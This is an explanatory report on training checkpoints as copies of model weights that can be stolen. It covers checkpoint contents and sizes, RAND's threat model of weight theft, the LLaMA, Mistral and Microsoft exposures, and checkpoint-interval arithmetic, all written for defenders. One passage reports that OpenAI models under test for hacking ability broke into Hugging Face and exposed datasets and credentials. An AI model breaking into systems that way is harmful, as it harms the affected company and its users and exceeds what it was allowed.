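# Training checkpoints as copies of model weights that can be stolen

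## What a training checkpoint contains and why every copy counts

A training checkpoint is a saved snapshot of an AI model partway through its training. Companies that train large models save one at regular intervals so that they can resume a run after a machine fails, and they often keep some of the files afterwards for testing or research. Every checkpoint contains the model's weights, which are the numbers the model has learned, often hundreds of billions of them. Anyone who has the weights, knows the model's architecture (the arrangement of calculations that use those numbers) and has enough computing power can run the model. A company that wants to keep a model to itself therefore has to guard its checkpoints as well as the version that customers use.

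The weights also move from the memory of the GPUs, the processors that do the training, to local and remote storage, and then to machines that test the model, adapt it to particular tasks (fine-tuning) or answer users' requests (serving). Each step can leave a copy behind, and stealing any one copy is enough to get the weights.

### From the training loop to the saved file

Training a language model repeats a short cycle. The model reads a batch of text and predicts each piece from the ones before it. A program measures the error and computes the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. An algorithm called the optimizer then adjusts the weights slightly, and the next batch begins.

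Most large models train with an optimizer called Adam or its close variant AdamW. Adam does not apply the raw gradient. For each weight w it keeps two running averages, one of the gradient g and one of the gradient squared. Leaving out some small corrections, every step computes:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here β₁ and β₂ are constants just below 1 that make the averages change slowly, η sets the overall step size, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradient keeps pointing the same way gets larger steps than one whose gradient fluctuates. The averages m and v make up the optimizer state.

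Running a finished model uses only w, but resuming its training normally uses the averages too. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), leaving them out of a checkpoint can cause large spikes or noisy updates after the restart, and *DataStates-LLM* (2026) also treats them as necessary for a restart. So a checkpoint normally stores three numbers for every weight.

Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, itemised a checkpoint from the Allen Institute for AI, saved at step 10,000 of training a model with 166.7 billion weights. The weights took 621 GiB, as did each of the optimizer's two averages (a GiB is about 7% more than a gigabyte). The remaining contents were the step counters, the position in the training data, the state of the random-number generator and the run's configuration, which together took roughly 0.04 GiB of the 1,863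 GiB total.

No single GPU can hold all this for a frontier model, so training software divides the state among many GPUs. It can put different layers on different machines, cut individual matrices into strips, or spread the optimizer state over GPUs that otherwise hold identical weights. Each GPU typically saves its own portion, called a shard, so a checkpoint on disk is usually a folder of many files. In the training runs described in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025), the GPUs that share the optimizer state write separate files to make saving faster. The Olmo software labels each saved piece with its place in the whole model, so a run can resume on a different arrangement of GPUs.

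A copy for serving is a smaller and simpler thing. It holds one number per weight, usually at 16 bits or fewer, in a format that the serving software can load, and it has no optimizer state. (Publishers of open models often call such a file a "checkpoint" too, but it cannot resume the original training run where it left off.)

One training run can produce both kinds of checkpoint. *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) describes a run at the data company Snowflake on a model with 125 billion weights, plus 55 billion more in two auxiliary parts that stayed fixed. The run saved a 923 GB checkpoint to the training machine's own drive for resuming, and wrote about 225 GB of 16-bit weights for serving and evaluation. After every training step, it also sent about 260 GB of weights to six serving engines on three other machines. Even this four-machine setup, tiny by frontier standards, held the weights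 in the trainer's memory, two sets of files and six engines at once.

### The size of a 405-billion-weight checkpoint

Meta's Llama 3 405B is a good example because Meta published so much about its training. Meta also released the weights, so nobody has a reason to steal this model. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* calculates the size of a checkpoint in a footnote by multiplying 405 billion weights by three numbers per weight and four bytes per 32-bit number, which gives 4,860 GB, or 4.86 TB.

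| Contents | Bytes per weight | Size at 405 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 32-bit | 4 | 1,620 GB |
| Running average of the gradient, 32-bit | 4 | 1,620 GB |
| Running average of the squared gradient, 32-bit | 4 | 1,620 GB |
| Full checkpoint | 12 | 4,860 GB |
| Weights only, 16-bit | 2 | 810 GB |
| Weights only, 8-bit | 1 | 405 GB |
| Weights only, 4-bit | 0.5 | 203 GB |

The GPUs that trained the model had 80 GB of memory each, so the training state alone would fill 61 of them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training used up to 16,000 GPUs and that each one saved between 1 MB and 4 GB.

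The usual figure is 12 bytes per weight, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates about 840 GB for a model of 70 billion weights, which is the same ratio. The figure varies with the software. Training software does most of its arithmetic on a 16-bit working copy of the weights and keeps a 32-bit master copy because 16-bit numbers are too coarse to register many of the small updates. Saving the working copy too raises the total to 14 bytes, the figure in *TierCheck* (2026), which would make 5.67 TB for Llama 3 405B. The Olmo software leaves the working copy out and rebuilds it on loading. Muon, a newer optimizer, lowers the total to 8 bytes because it keeps one average per weight where Adam keeps two. Yao and He used Muon for most of their model, which is why their full checkpoint was only about four times the size of their new serving weights.

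Someone who only wants to run the model needs only a small part of the checkpoint. Two thirds of it is optimizer state, which they can discard. Storing the remaining weights in 16 bits instead of 32 halves their size, leaving a copy one sixth the size of the full checkpoint. The model did most of its computing in training at 16-bit precision anyway. A 4-bit copy is one twenty-fourth the size of the full checkpoint. Storing weights with fewer bits, called quantization, reduces quality somewhat, by an amount that depends on the model and the method.

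The sizes of open models fit this arithmetic. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists Qwen3-235B at 437.9 GiB in 16-bit numbers, or two bytes per weight. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has more weights, 284 billion, but takes up only 148.7 GiB, a little over half a byte per weight, because it stores them in a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers.

A thief who wants to train the model further doesn't much need the optimizer state either. Restarting the original run without it is rough, but people routinely fine-tune published models without having their optimizer state.

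Defenders tend to treat a frontier model's size as protection. RAND (2024), the US policy research organisation, assumed in its study of weight theft that models run to terabytes and that their size makes copying easier to notice or stop. The assumption is reasonable, but the size that matters for defence is that of the smallest version worth stealing. For a model like Llama 3 405B, that is a few hundred gigabytes, however large the checkpoint is.

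### Who would take the weights, and from where

RAND interviewed 32 experts for that study, 14 of them senior staff at the companies that build the most capable models, and sorted attackers by their resources. Criminal groups and industrial spies might sell a model or use it themselves. Employees who have a grievance or are paid by an outsider may already have access to the files, and the experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Intelligence services and state-backed hackers have the most resources. RAND judged the leading ones capable of more than a hundred serious operations a year, and several of the national security experts said the public never hears about the vast majority of such attacks.

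Anyone who steals a checkpoint gets the product of an expensive training run without paying for the training. RAND cited reported costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Running the model costs very little by comparison. RAND estimated under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The developer can't monitor what the stolen copy does, refuse a request, close the thief's account or recall the copy.

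To use stolen weights, a thief needs computing power and the model's architecture. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights because so many engineers have to know it. A checkpoint may reveal much of it. The Olmo files record the name and shape of every block of weights, the configuration of the run, and a manifest of the training data. These records take up very little space and would help a thief make sense of the rest of the checkpoint.

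RAND listed 38 ways to get at model weights, in nine categories. One category, attacks that bypass the main security system, includes "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". Some of these copies are made on purpose, such as a backup or a research team's local version, but the security team doesn't know about them or hasn't put much effort into protecting them. Others survive by accident, and nobody knows they exist. RAND's examples of these are training checkpoints, other files left over from training, and a copy that a researcher meant to delete later.

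The evidence for this entry comes from outside AI, and none of it involves model weights. RAND pointed to a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee whose stolen laptop held personal records on 17.5 million people, to attackers who found Uber's user data in backups on a less secure system, and to a USB stick with Heathrow Airport's security arrangements that an employee dropped in the street. These cases show how copies can expose protected data. Uber's attackers, for example, did not have to get past the protection around the live database, because the backups held the same data. Training clusters seem at least as prone to this problem. They break down so often that teams save checkpoints constantly, and each checkpoint is another full set of weights that somebody must remember to delete. RAND therefore calls for gathering all copies onto a few monitored systems from the second of its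 five security levels upwards.

### The arithmetic of several copies

Elementary probability shows how much an extra copy adds to the risk. Suppose that a company has n copies of its weights, and that the chance of a thief taking copy i in a given year is pᵢ. Copy i then survives the year with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the thefts are independent of one another, the chance that all the copies survive is the product of these terms, and the chance of losing at least one is whatever remains:

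P(at least one copy stolen) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Nobody has published reliable values for the pᵢ. RAND scored its attack methods from 1 to 5, but the scores are a rough consensus on whether a single operation by a given type of attacker would succeed, and RAND cautioned that success becomes more likely when many attackers try. The numbers from here on are invented to show how the formula behaves and don't describe any actual company.

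If ten copies each have a 1% chance of theft per year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If the same ten copies are in one storage system behind one set of credentials, so that a thief who can reach any of them can reach them all, the chance is 1%. Most real arrangements will lie in between. For example, if the shared system has a 1% chance of a breach and each copy also has a separate 0.1% chance of theft, say because a different team can read it, the total is about 2%.

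It is useful to count independently exposed copies, meaning those a thief could take without breaching the controls that guard the others. Ten replicas in the same locked room count as one exposure. An export to a researcher's workstation adds a second, even if it is only a sixth the size of a replica.

Exposures also differ in how likely they are to lead to theft. Suppose a company has one well-guarded copy at 1% and one forgotten checkpoint at 10%. The formula gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.90, or 10.9%, which is worse than ten independent copies at 1% each. Deleting the well-guarded copy would lower the risk only to 10%, while deleting the forgotten one would lower it to 1%. The number of copies still matters when they are independently exposed, since ten well-guarded copies carry nearly as much risk as one forgotten one. But a company that halves its stock of checkpoints and misses the one on an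 unmonitored server has done very little for its security, so securing the weakest independently exposed copy should come before reducing the total.

The formula treats all copies as equally worth stealing, but a checkpoint from the first week of a run is a much poorer model than the final one, so a company might sensibly tolerate more risk on it.

The risk of theft grows with time, as it does with the number of copies. If the yearly chances stay the same and each year is independent of the last, the well-guarded copy alone has about a 5% chance of being stolen over five years. If the forgotten checkpoint is also kept, the chance that at least one of the two is stolen rises to 44%.

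## Three exposures of stored models: LLaMA, Mistral and Microsoft's 38 terabytes

The probabilities in that arithmetic are invented, but some stored models have leaked or been exposed. Meta's language model LLaMA leaked in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing the weights with researchers. In September 2023, Microsoft disclosed that its AI researchers had left 38 terabytes of private files open to anyone who followed a link on a public web page. In January 2024, an employee of a customer leaked a model belonging to Mistral, a French AI company. All of these were secondary copies held outside the company's main store, and nobody broke into a training cluster to get them.

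### LLaMA: weights sent to approved researchers

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 in several sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights. At the time, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI kept their newest models on their own servers and only let customers send requests to them. Meta let approved applicants download the weights. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta considered applications from academics, industrial laboratories, and people in government and civil society case by case, and licensed the model for noncommercial research.

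On 3 March, someone posted the files as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board, The Verge Today reported. Everyone who downloads a torrent also shares pieces of it with others, so the owner has no central server to shut down. By the time CyberScoop covered the leak, several torrents were circulating and someone had proposed adding a link to one of them to Meta's page on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Meta didn't deny the leak when Vice asked. A spokesperson said that some people had tried to get round the approval process, and that the company still thought it was releasing the model the right way.

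Much of what is known about Meta's attempt to take the files back comes from a developer known online as shawwn, who defeated it. He told The Verge that the leaker had accidentally included in the torrent the download link Meta had sent them. He took this to mean that an approved recipient had leaked the model, and thought Meta could identify the person by checking the link against its records. He publicised the link, and by his account, which is the only source for these times, Meta switched it off within two hours. About 90 minutes later he had a complete copy on another company's servers and had changed his download script to fetch the files from there.

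On 20 March a contractor acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright takedown notice against shawwn's repository, llama-dl. GitHub removed the repository and all the copies other users had made of it, 403 in total. The repository seems to have held the download script, with the weights stored elsewhere. If so, the takedown did not remove the weights. Meta also asked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to take down a page built around LLaMA. A Hugging Face employee, osanseviero, posted the request publicly in *Legal issue(s)* and invited both sides to comment.

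The legal pressure worked on people who already meant to respect Meta's rights, but it could not reach the torrents. Researchers at Stanford had fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions, creating a model called Alpaca, and DeepLearning.AI reported in *Runaway LLaMA* that they were withholding its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. In June the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that such models, once public, "will always be available to bad actors".

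The senators also asked how many researchers Meta had approved. The number matters because each recipient held a copy that could leak independently of the others. If, to invent some numbers again, Meta had approved a thousand people and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the files, by choice or by carelessness, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. Blumenthal and Hawley thought that Meta should have known the model would spread. They asked whether it had considered letting researchers use LLaMA through Meta's own servers, so they could study the model's behaviour without holding a copy.

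The LLaMA leak is weak evidence about how hard it is to steal weights that a company is trying to keep secret, because Meta had shared them with a large group under a licence and went on to publish the weights of later models to everyone. The leak is much better evidence about how hard it is to recall weights once they are out. Meta acted within hours on the one link it controlled, but failed because other people already had complete copies.

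### Mistral: a compressed copy at a customer

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called miqudev posted *miqu-1-70b*, a language model with 70 billion weights and no named maker, on Hugging Face. A link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. People who tried it noticed how good it was, and some guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed within days that the model was his company's. VentureBeat quoted him as saying that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had retrained it from Meta's Llama 2 as soon as it got access to its full computing cluster, so that it could quickly start working with a few customers. A watermark, a hidden mark that lets an owner recognise its own copy, may help trace a leak but doesn't stop anyone from running the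 file.

The leaked files were too small for their size to protect them from theft. Miqudev offered the model in three compressed versions of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB, which would all fit together on a cheap memory stick. The largest uses about 5.6 bits per weight, and a full training checkpoint of the same model would be about 17 times its size. One user reported running the model on a rented server that cost $30 a month and had an ordinary processor and no GPU. The employee who leaked the model didn't even have to compress it, since Mistral had already supplied it in compressed form.

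The leaked Mistral model still had value despite its age and compression. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that early testers found it at least as good as Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, in most of their tests, and that on one benchmark only OpenAI's GPT-4 beat it. These were quick tests by enthusiasts, so the results may overstate the model's quality. Still, people outside Mistral thought it was among the best models they could download, although the company regarded it as an old model that it had since improved on. A company that decides which old checkpoints to keep should value them as an outsider would, because an outsider may have nothing better.

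Instead of asking Hugging Face to remove the files, Mensch proposed an edit to the page's description under the title "Might consider attribution". About ten months later, the edit was in place and all three files were still there. Mistral never tried to recall the model, so it is unknown whether it could have done so in the first hours. By the time Mensch replied, a recall would have been difficult. One user commented under his proposal that people had already converted the files back to 16-bit numbers several times. The conversion can't restore the precision lost in quantization, as another commenter pointed out, but it puts the weights in a form that people can train further.

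Others then built on the conversions. *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, on Hugging Face, stacks three overlapping blocks of layers from one of them (1 to 40, 21 to 60 and 41 to 80) to make a model of 103 billion weights. Its credits name the leaked model, the 16-bit conversion and the "unreleased" Mistral original, so Mistral could trace where the model came from. Most people who copy a file leave no such record. Deleting miqudev's page would not have removed this larger model or the conversion it came from.

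Mensch said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", so this leak, like LLaMA's, doesn't show that anyone defeated serious protection. RAND's experts had warned about insiders, and here the insider worked for a customer rather than for Mistral. Mistral could choose its customers and mark their copies, but it couldn't supervise their staff. A developer that hands over weights depends on everyone who can open the file to keep them secure.

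### Microsoft: one link to a whole storage account

The third exposure began when Microsoft's AI researchers shared code and models for image recognition through a GitHub repository. They told visitors to download the models from a storage account on Azure, the company's cloud service. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a string of characters that gives anyone with the link access to stored files. Whoever creates a token chooses which files it covers, what the holder may do with them and when it expires. The researchers' token covered the entire account, allowed the holder to overwrite and delete files as well as read them, and was valid until 2051.

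The security company Wiz followed the link in June 2023 and found 38 TB of private data in the account, besides the public models (*38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*). The data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 Microsoft employees.

The account held public image-recognition models, stored as checkpoints. Neither Wiz nor Microsoft says whether the private data included any unreleased models, so this is not a known leak of secret weights. But companies also keep checkpoints of their own models in cloud storage accounts, and a link like this one would expose them in the same way. 38 TB is enough for seven full checkpoints of a model the size of Llama 3 405B, or more than forty copies of its weights in 16-bit numbers.

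The researchers published the token in July 2020 with an expiry date in October 2021. The day after that date, they extended the token by thirty years. Microsoft advises letting such tokens last an hour or less.

Wiz found that the account still looked completely private in Azure's settings. A user creates this kind of token on their own computer by signing it with the account's key, and Azure keeps no record of it. A register of storage locations would have listed the account correctly but not the open link to it. Microsoft scans its public repositories for exposed credentials, and the scan found this link, but Microsoft (2023) acknowledged that it had wrongly marked the finding as a false positive.

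Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled the token two days later. Because the files were still on Microsoft's servers, this cut off everyone who relied on the link. Cancelling the token did not affect files that had already been downloaded, though, and neither company says whether anyone besides Wiz had used the link in the previous three years. There may be no record, because Azure logs the use of tokens only if the account's owner has switched logging on. Wiz noted that the logs cost extra and can get expensive on a busy account.

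Microsoft concluded that the incident had exposed no customer data and put no other internal service at risk. Wiz, however, reported that the backups included passwords to Microsoft services. A company can't judge this kind of exposure just by counting the files in the account, because passwords in those files may open other systems. If one of the passwords in the backups had opened a store of model weights, the weights would have been exposed too, even though they were stored elsewhere.

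Wiz also warned that the token allowed overwriting, so an attacker could have replaced the models with infected ones. The model files were in a format that can contain program code, which runs when someone loads the file, so the attack could have reached everyone who trusted Microsoft's repository. Wiz doesn't report that anyone did this.

Wiz recommended a separate storage account for anything meant for outsiders. There, the same overly permissive token would have exposed only files that Microsoft was already giving away, although an attacker could still have tampered with them. The advice applies equally to a laboratory that publishes some checkpoints and keeps others private.

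### Break-ins at companies that host models

In each of these cases, someone with legitimate access exposed the files, by choice or by mistake. Attackers have also targeted companies that store and run models for others. In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. According to ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*, Hugging Face said the breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials. The article does not list model weights among the exposed data.

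Two breaches at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, came closer to the theft of a checkpoint. In the first, which Fireworks reported in early October 2026, attackers used the company's internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. They reached payment information and, in some cases, confidential data, datasets and "partially created" AI models, according to *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by the Ukrainian agency UNN. In the second, on 24 October, attackers got in through a cloud provider that houses Fireworks' servers and obtained tens of thousands of files.

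"Partially created" probably means partly trained. If so, the attackers had reached something very like a training checkpoint. UNN does not report whose models these were, how large they were, or whether the attackers copied them or only had access to them. Fireworks specialises in running openly published models, so a customer's unfinished model there was most likely one of these with the customer's fine-tuning added. A thief would get the customer's work and perhaps learn something about its private data, but would not get a secret frontier model, because anyone can already download the original.

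The attackers may not have wanted the weights. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, citing TechCrunch, reported that after the second breach Fireworks said it believed the attackers were after money and may have meant to sell other people access to language models. A thief who can use a model through someone else's account doesn't need the weights or the computers to run them. The owner can stop this kind of theft by cancelling the credentials, but can't stop someone from using a copied checkpoint that way.

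## Llama 3 405B: how hardware failures set the checkpoint interval

Meta and Mistral had shared the copies that leaked. A training run also saves copies of its weights, because hardware fails repeatedly and the run needs a recent copy to resume from. How many it should save depends largely on how often the hardware fails and how long each save takes. Meta published a count of what interrupted the Llama 3 405B run.

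### What stopped the run

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* covers 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, during which the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for instance to update firmware or change the configuration. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of about one every three hours.

The individual GPUs were fairly reliable. Over about 21 million GPU-hours, they averaged roughly one failure from any cause per 50,000 GPU-hours, or one every nearly six years for a single GPU. But training at this scale is usually synchronous, meaning that all the GPUs must finish a step and exchange results before any can begin the next. If one drops out, the other 16,383 wait while software replaces the failed machine and loads the last checkpoint onto the whole cluster.

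Grouping Meta's counts by cause gives this breakdown:

| Cause | Unexpected stops | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and their memory | 268 | 64% |
| Software bugs and dependencies | 56 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Other server parts | 21 | 5% |
| Unknown | 7 | 2% |

Meta's paper lists 148 stops from faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The percentage must be wrong, because the counts add up to exactly 419 while the percentages add up to only about 95%. The same error affects Meta's statement that GPU problems caused 58.7% of the unexpected stops, where the counts give 64%. Data Center Dynamics repeated the 30.1% in its news report.

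Staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, and automation handled everything else. So Meta had software that could read the latest checkpoint at any hour without human approval. Any company that wants unattended restarts needs similar software, and has to protect its access as carefully as the checkpoint files.

Planned stops lose no work if the team saves just beforehand, so they add saves without adding to the failure rate. They can be frequent. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), on training at TikTok's Chinese owner, reports 9,582 manual interruptions, mostly for engineers to change code or test new settings.

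### The interval that loses the least time

Saving often limits the work lost in each failure, but every save takes time away from training. Epoch AI balances these losses with a formula in which t is the time between saves, c is the training time lost to each save, g is the number of GPUs and λ is the failure rate of one GPU.

The run loses c out of every t to saving, which is a fraction c/t. The cluster as a whole fails at the rate gλ. A failure is equally likely at any moment between two saves, so on average it destroys half an interval of work, t/2, and the run loses a fraction gλt/2 to repeating that work. The total share of time lost is:

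L(t) = c/t + gλt/2

As t grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows. The loss is smallest where the derivative is zero:

dL/dt = −c/t² + gλ/2 = 0

Solving for t gives the best interval:

t = √(2c / (gλ))

At this interval the two terms are equal, and the total loss is √(2cgλ). Epoch derived the formula independently and then found that Young had published an equivalent one in 1974.

Epoch calculated c for Llama 3 405B as 2.43 seconds by dividing the 4.86 TB checkpoint by the 2 TB per second that Meta's storage could sustain. With 16,384 GPUs and one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, the cluster fails about every 10,990 seconds. The best interval is then √(2 × 2.43 × 10,990), or 231 seconds, just under 4 minutes. At that interval, the run loses 2.1% of its time, half to saving checkpoints and half to repeating work. *Checkmate* (2025), a proposal for reducing the overhead of checkpointing,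 assumes 4.58 seconds per training step for a similar run, so the interval would be about 50 steps.

At that pace, 54 days of training would produce about 20,000 checkpoints, which would take 98 petabytes (PB) to store. Epoch and others treat the 54 days as the whole run, but Meta calls them a "snapshot period", so the total for the full run could be higher.

The share of GPU time lost rises slowly on either side of the best interval. Saving every 8 minutes would raise it from 2.1% to 2.7%, and saving every 15 minutes would raise it to about 4.4%. A company could therefore make a quarter as many checkpoints by giving up another 2.3% of its GPU time. On this cluster, that is a real but not prohibitive loss, equal to leaving about 370 GPUs idle.

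Epoch describes the 2.1% as the time spent on checkpointing and failure recovery, but the formula leaves out the restart. Epoch separately estimates that reloading the checkpoint took roughly five minutes, because many groups of GPUs each had to read their own copy of the state. Five minutes every three hours is another 2.8%, which would bring the total to nearly 5%. That still fits Meta's report that it spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

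Restart time hardly affects the best interval, however. *SPARe* (2026), on training with more than 100,000 GPUs, gives a version of the formula from Saxena and colleagues that includes restart time. With Epoch's numbers, including a five-minute restart raises the best interval only from 231 to 237 seconds.

### What Meta says it did

The 4-minute interval is Epoch's estimate of what Meta should have done. Meta's paper doesn't give an interval, but says the company aimed to shorten the pause during each save and to save more often, so that it lost less work. It also describes bursts of checkpoint writing that briefly used all of the storage system's capacity.

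The best interval depends heavily on c, which nobody outside Meta knows. Epoch assumed that the storage ran at its sustained speed and that the GPUs waited for the whole write. At the system's peak speed of 7 TB per second, a save would take 0.7 seconds and the best interval would be about 2 minutes. But storage often runs well below its rated speed. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which studied a cluster of 504 newer B200 GPUs, reported that saves wrote at an average of 16% of the speed the storage could reach. That cluster was much smaller, and its operators blamed its storage problems partly on an arrangement between organisations. If Meta's storage had run at 16% of its sustained speed, c would have been 15 seconds and the best interval nearly 10 minutes.

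Saving can also slow the GPUs for reasons other than storage speed. *FFTrainer* (2025) points out that copying a full checkpoint out of GPU memory interrupts the calculations in progress. Meta (2026) reports that checkpoints caused sharp spikes in traffic and congestion that eventually stalled GPUs, until it made the software adjust its own speed. Meta still lists saving without stalls at larger scale as future work.

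Two rules of thumb give other estimates for a run of this size. MLCommons, the industry group behind the MLPerf benchmarks, recommends about 20 saves per expected failure. Glenn Lockwood of the storage company VAST Data suggests saving at intervals of one-tenth the average time between failures, though he admits that the fraction is fairly arbitrary (Lockwood (2025), in *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*).

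| Estimate for about 16,000 GPUs | Interval | Saves in 54 days | Storage if all were kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's formula | 3.9 minutes | 20,200 | 98 PB |
| MLCommons' rule | 9.3 minutes | 8,400 | 41 PB |
| Lockwood's rule | 15 minutes | 5,200 | 25 PB |

The last column uses 4.86 TB per checkpoint throughout. Even the lowest row means thousands of complete sets of weights from one run.

Lockwood also analysed 85,000 checkpoints that arrived on VAST's storage from 40 large training runs, an average of about 2,100 per run. In one run, on a model with about 800 billion weights, they arrived every 40 minutes. That is much less often than the formula suggests. Lockwood thinks teams save more frequently to drives inside the training machines and copy only some of these saves to shared storage, but he couldn't observe those machines directly. VAST sells storage, but the study concludes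 that customers need less storage speed than they might think, which doesn't obviously help VAST sell more.

Under the formula, faster saving also leads to more copies of the weights that could be stolen. The best interval shrinks with the square root of c, so if a save takes a quarter as long, it is best to save twice as often. Checkmate simulates a checkpoint that takes only 10 milliseconds. With that figure, the formula gives a save every 15 seconds for Llama 3 405B, or over 300,000 saves in 54 days.

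### Failure rates in larger and newer clusters

The simplest assumption is that failures grow in proportion to the number of GPUs. *SPARe* cites a 2025 study by Kokolis and colleagues that confirmed this for jobs with more than 32 GPUs. Figures from MLCommons also rise almost in proportion, from 7.67 failures a day at 16,000 accelerators to about 48 at 100,000, although MLCommons describes the growth as exponential.

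The failure rate per GPU is much less certain. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a 1,024-GPU job at Meta that failed every 7.9 hours, about six times as often per GPU as the Llama 3 run. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) collects figures from earlier papers, including one for OPT-175B, an older Meta model, and one for a 3,000-GPU cluster at its most reliable. The most useful recent figures are in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta.

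| Job or cluster | GPUs | Time between failures | GPU-hours per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's OPT-175B (*The Ghost in the Datacenter*) | 992 | 14 hours | 14,000 |
| Another Meta job (*TrainMover*) | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 8,100 |
| Unnamed cluster, at best (*The Ghost in the Datacenter*) | 3,000 | 56.6 hours | 170,000 |
| Llama 3 405B (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 |
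| Recurring Meta job (Salpekar and colleagues) | about 32,000 | about 2.6 hours | 83,000 |
| Meta at 100,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 |

The last column is calculated from the others, except for the 32,000-GPU job, for which Salpekar and colleagues give 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The conversion assumes eight GPUs per server. The sources also differ in what they count, since the OPT figure is for restarts and some of the others are for failures. Still, the range is twentyfold, and size clearly doesn't explain all of it.

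Meta's 32,000-GPU job was more reliable per server than the Llama 3 run, which had about 3.8 unexpected stops per 1,000 servers per day. Salpekar and colleagues attribute this to work on specific faults and the quick removal of malfunctioning GPUs. Faulty GPU calculations fell from 35% of unexpected stops to 7%, and the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory became the largest cause at 23%. Newer hardware isn't necessarily more dependable, since *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that H100s go less than a third as long between memory errors as the older A100s.

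If the failure rate per GPU had been the same at 100,000 GPUs as at 32,000, failures would have come every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues put the interval at 18 minutes. One possible reason for the higher rate is that large clusters are often new. Epoch notes that new hardware tends to fail more because of manufacturing and installation faults, whereas the operators of a recurring job have had time to remove bad machines.

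With Epoch's failure rate and the same 2.43-second save, the best interval at 100,000 GPUs falls to about 90 seconds, or some 50,000 saves in 54 days. With a failure every 18 minutes, it falls to 72 seconds. MLCommons' rule also gives about 90 seconds at this size. Its interval is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs, while the formula's is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so the two estimates differ widely for smaller clusters and happen to agree near 100,000 GPUs. *Deep Dive Into Checkpointing* (2026), from the storage industry association SNIA, models 50 to 60 failures a day and a save every 30 to 40 seconds, which would be more than 2,000 saves a day.

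Salpekar and colleagues at Meta write a checkpoint to remote storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes at about 20 seconds per step. If every failure had forced the whole cluster back to its last stored checkpoint, progress would have been very slow, because failures came 18 minutes apart on average and the cluster would have got through a 33-minute interval without one only about one time in six.

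The long interval is workable because a failed group of GPUs can rejoin by copying the current state from the memory of healthy ones, so Meta needs the stored checkpoint only to restart the whole system. Meta adopted this method mainly because restarting all 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes, which left only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training. Recovering one group while the others kept training cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80%. Epoch's formula, which ignores restarts, would have predicted a loss of only about 5% at this size.

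Saving every 33 minutes for 54 days would produce about 2,300 stored checkpoints, not 50,000. A larger cluster therefore doesn't necessarily write more files. The number depends heavily on how the company recovers from failures, so a defender would have to ask the training team how many copies a run makes.

### Saves and surviving copies

The interval sets how often a run saves, but the number of checkpoints that exist at any moment also depends on how many old ones the company keeps. If the Llama 3 run had saved every 4 minutes and deleted all but the latest three, its checkpoints would have occupied less than 15 TB at a time. Also keeping one per day would have added 262 TB by the end. Meta had enough storage to keep every checkpoint. Together they would have taken up 98 PB of the 240 PB in its storage system for the run, though that would have left less space for the training data.

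Engineers have good reason to keep more than the latest checkpoint, because GPUs occasionally produce wrong numbers without reporting an error. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical problems caused 37 stops, which engineers traced to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly became enormous. If nobody notices such damage at once, every later checkpoint contains it too, and the team needs one saved before it happened.

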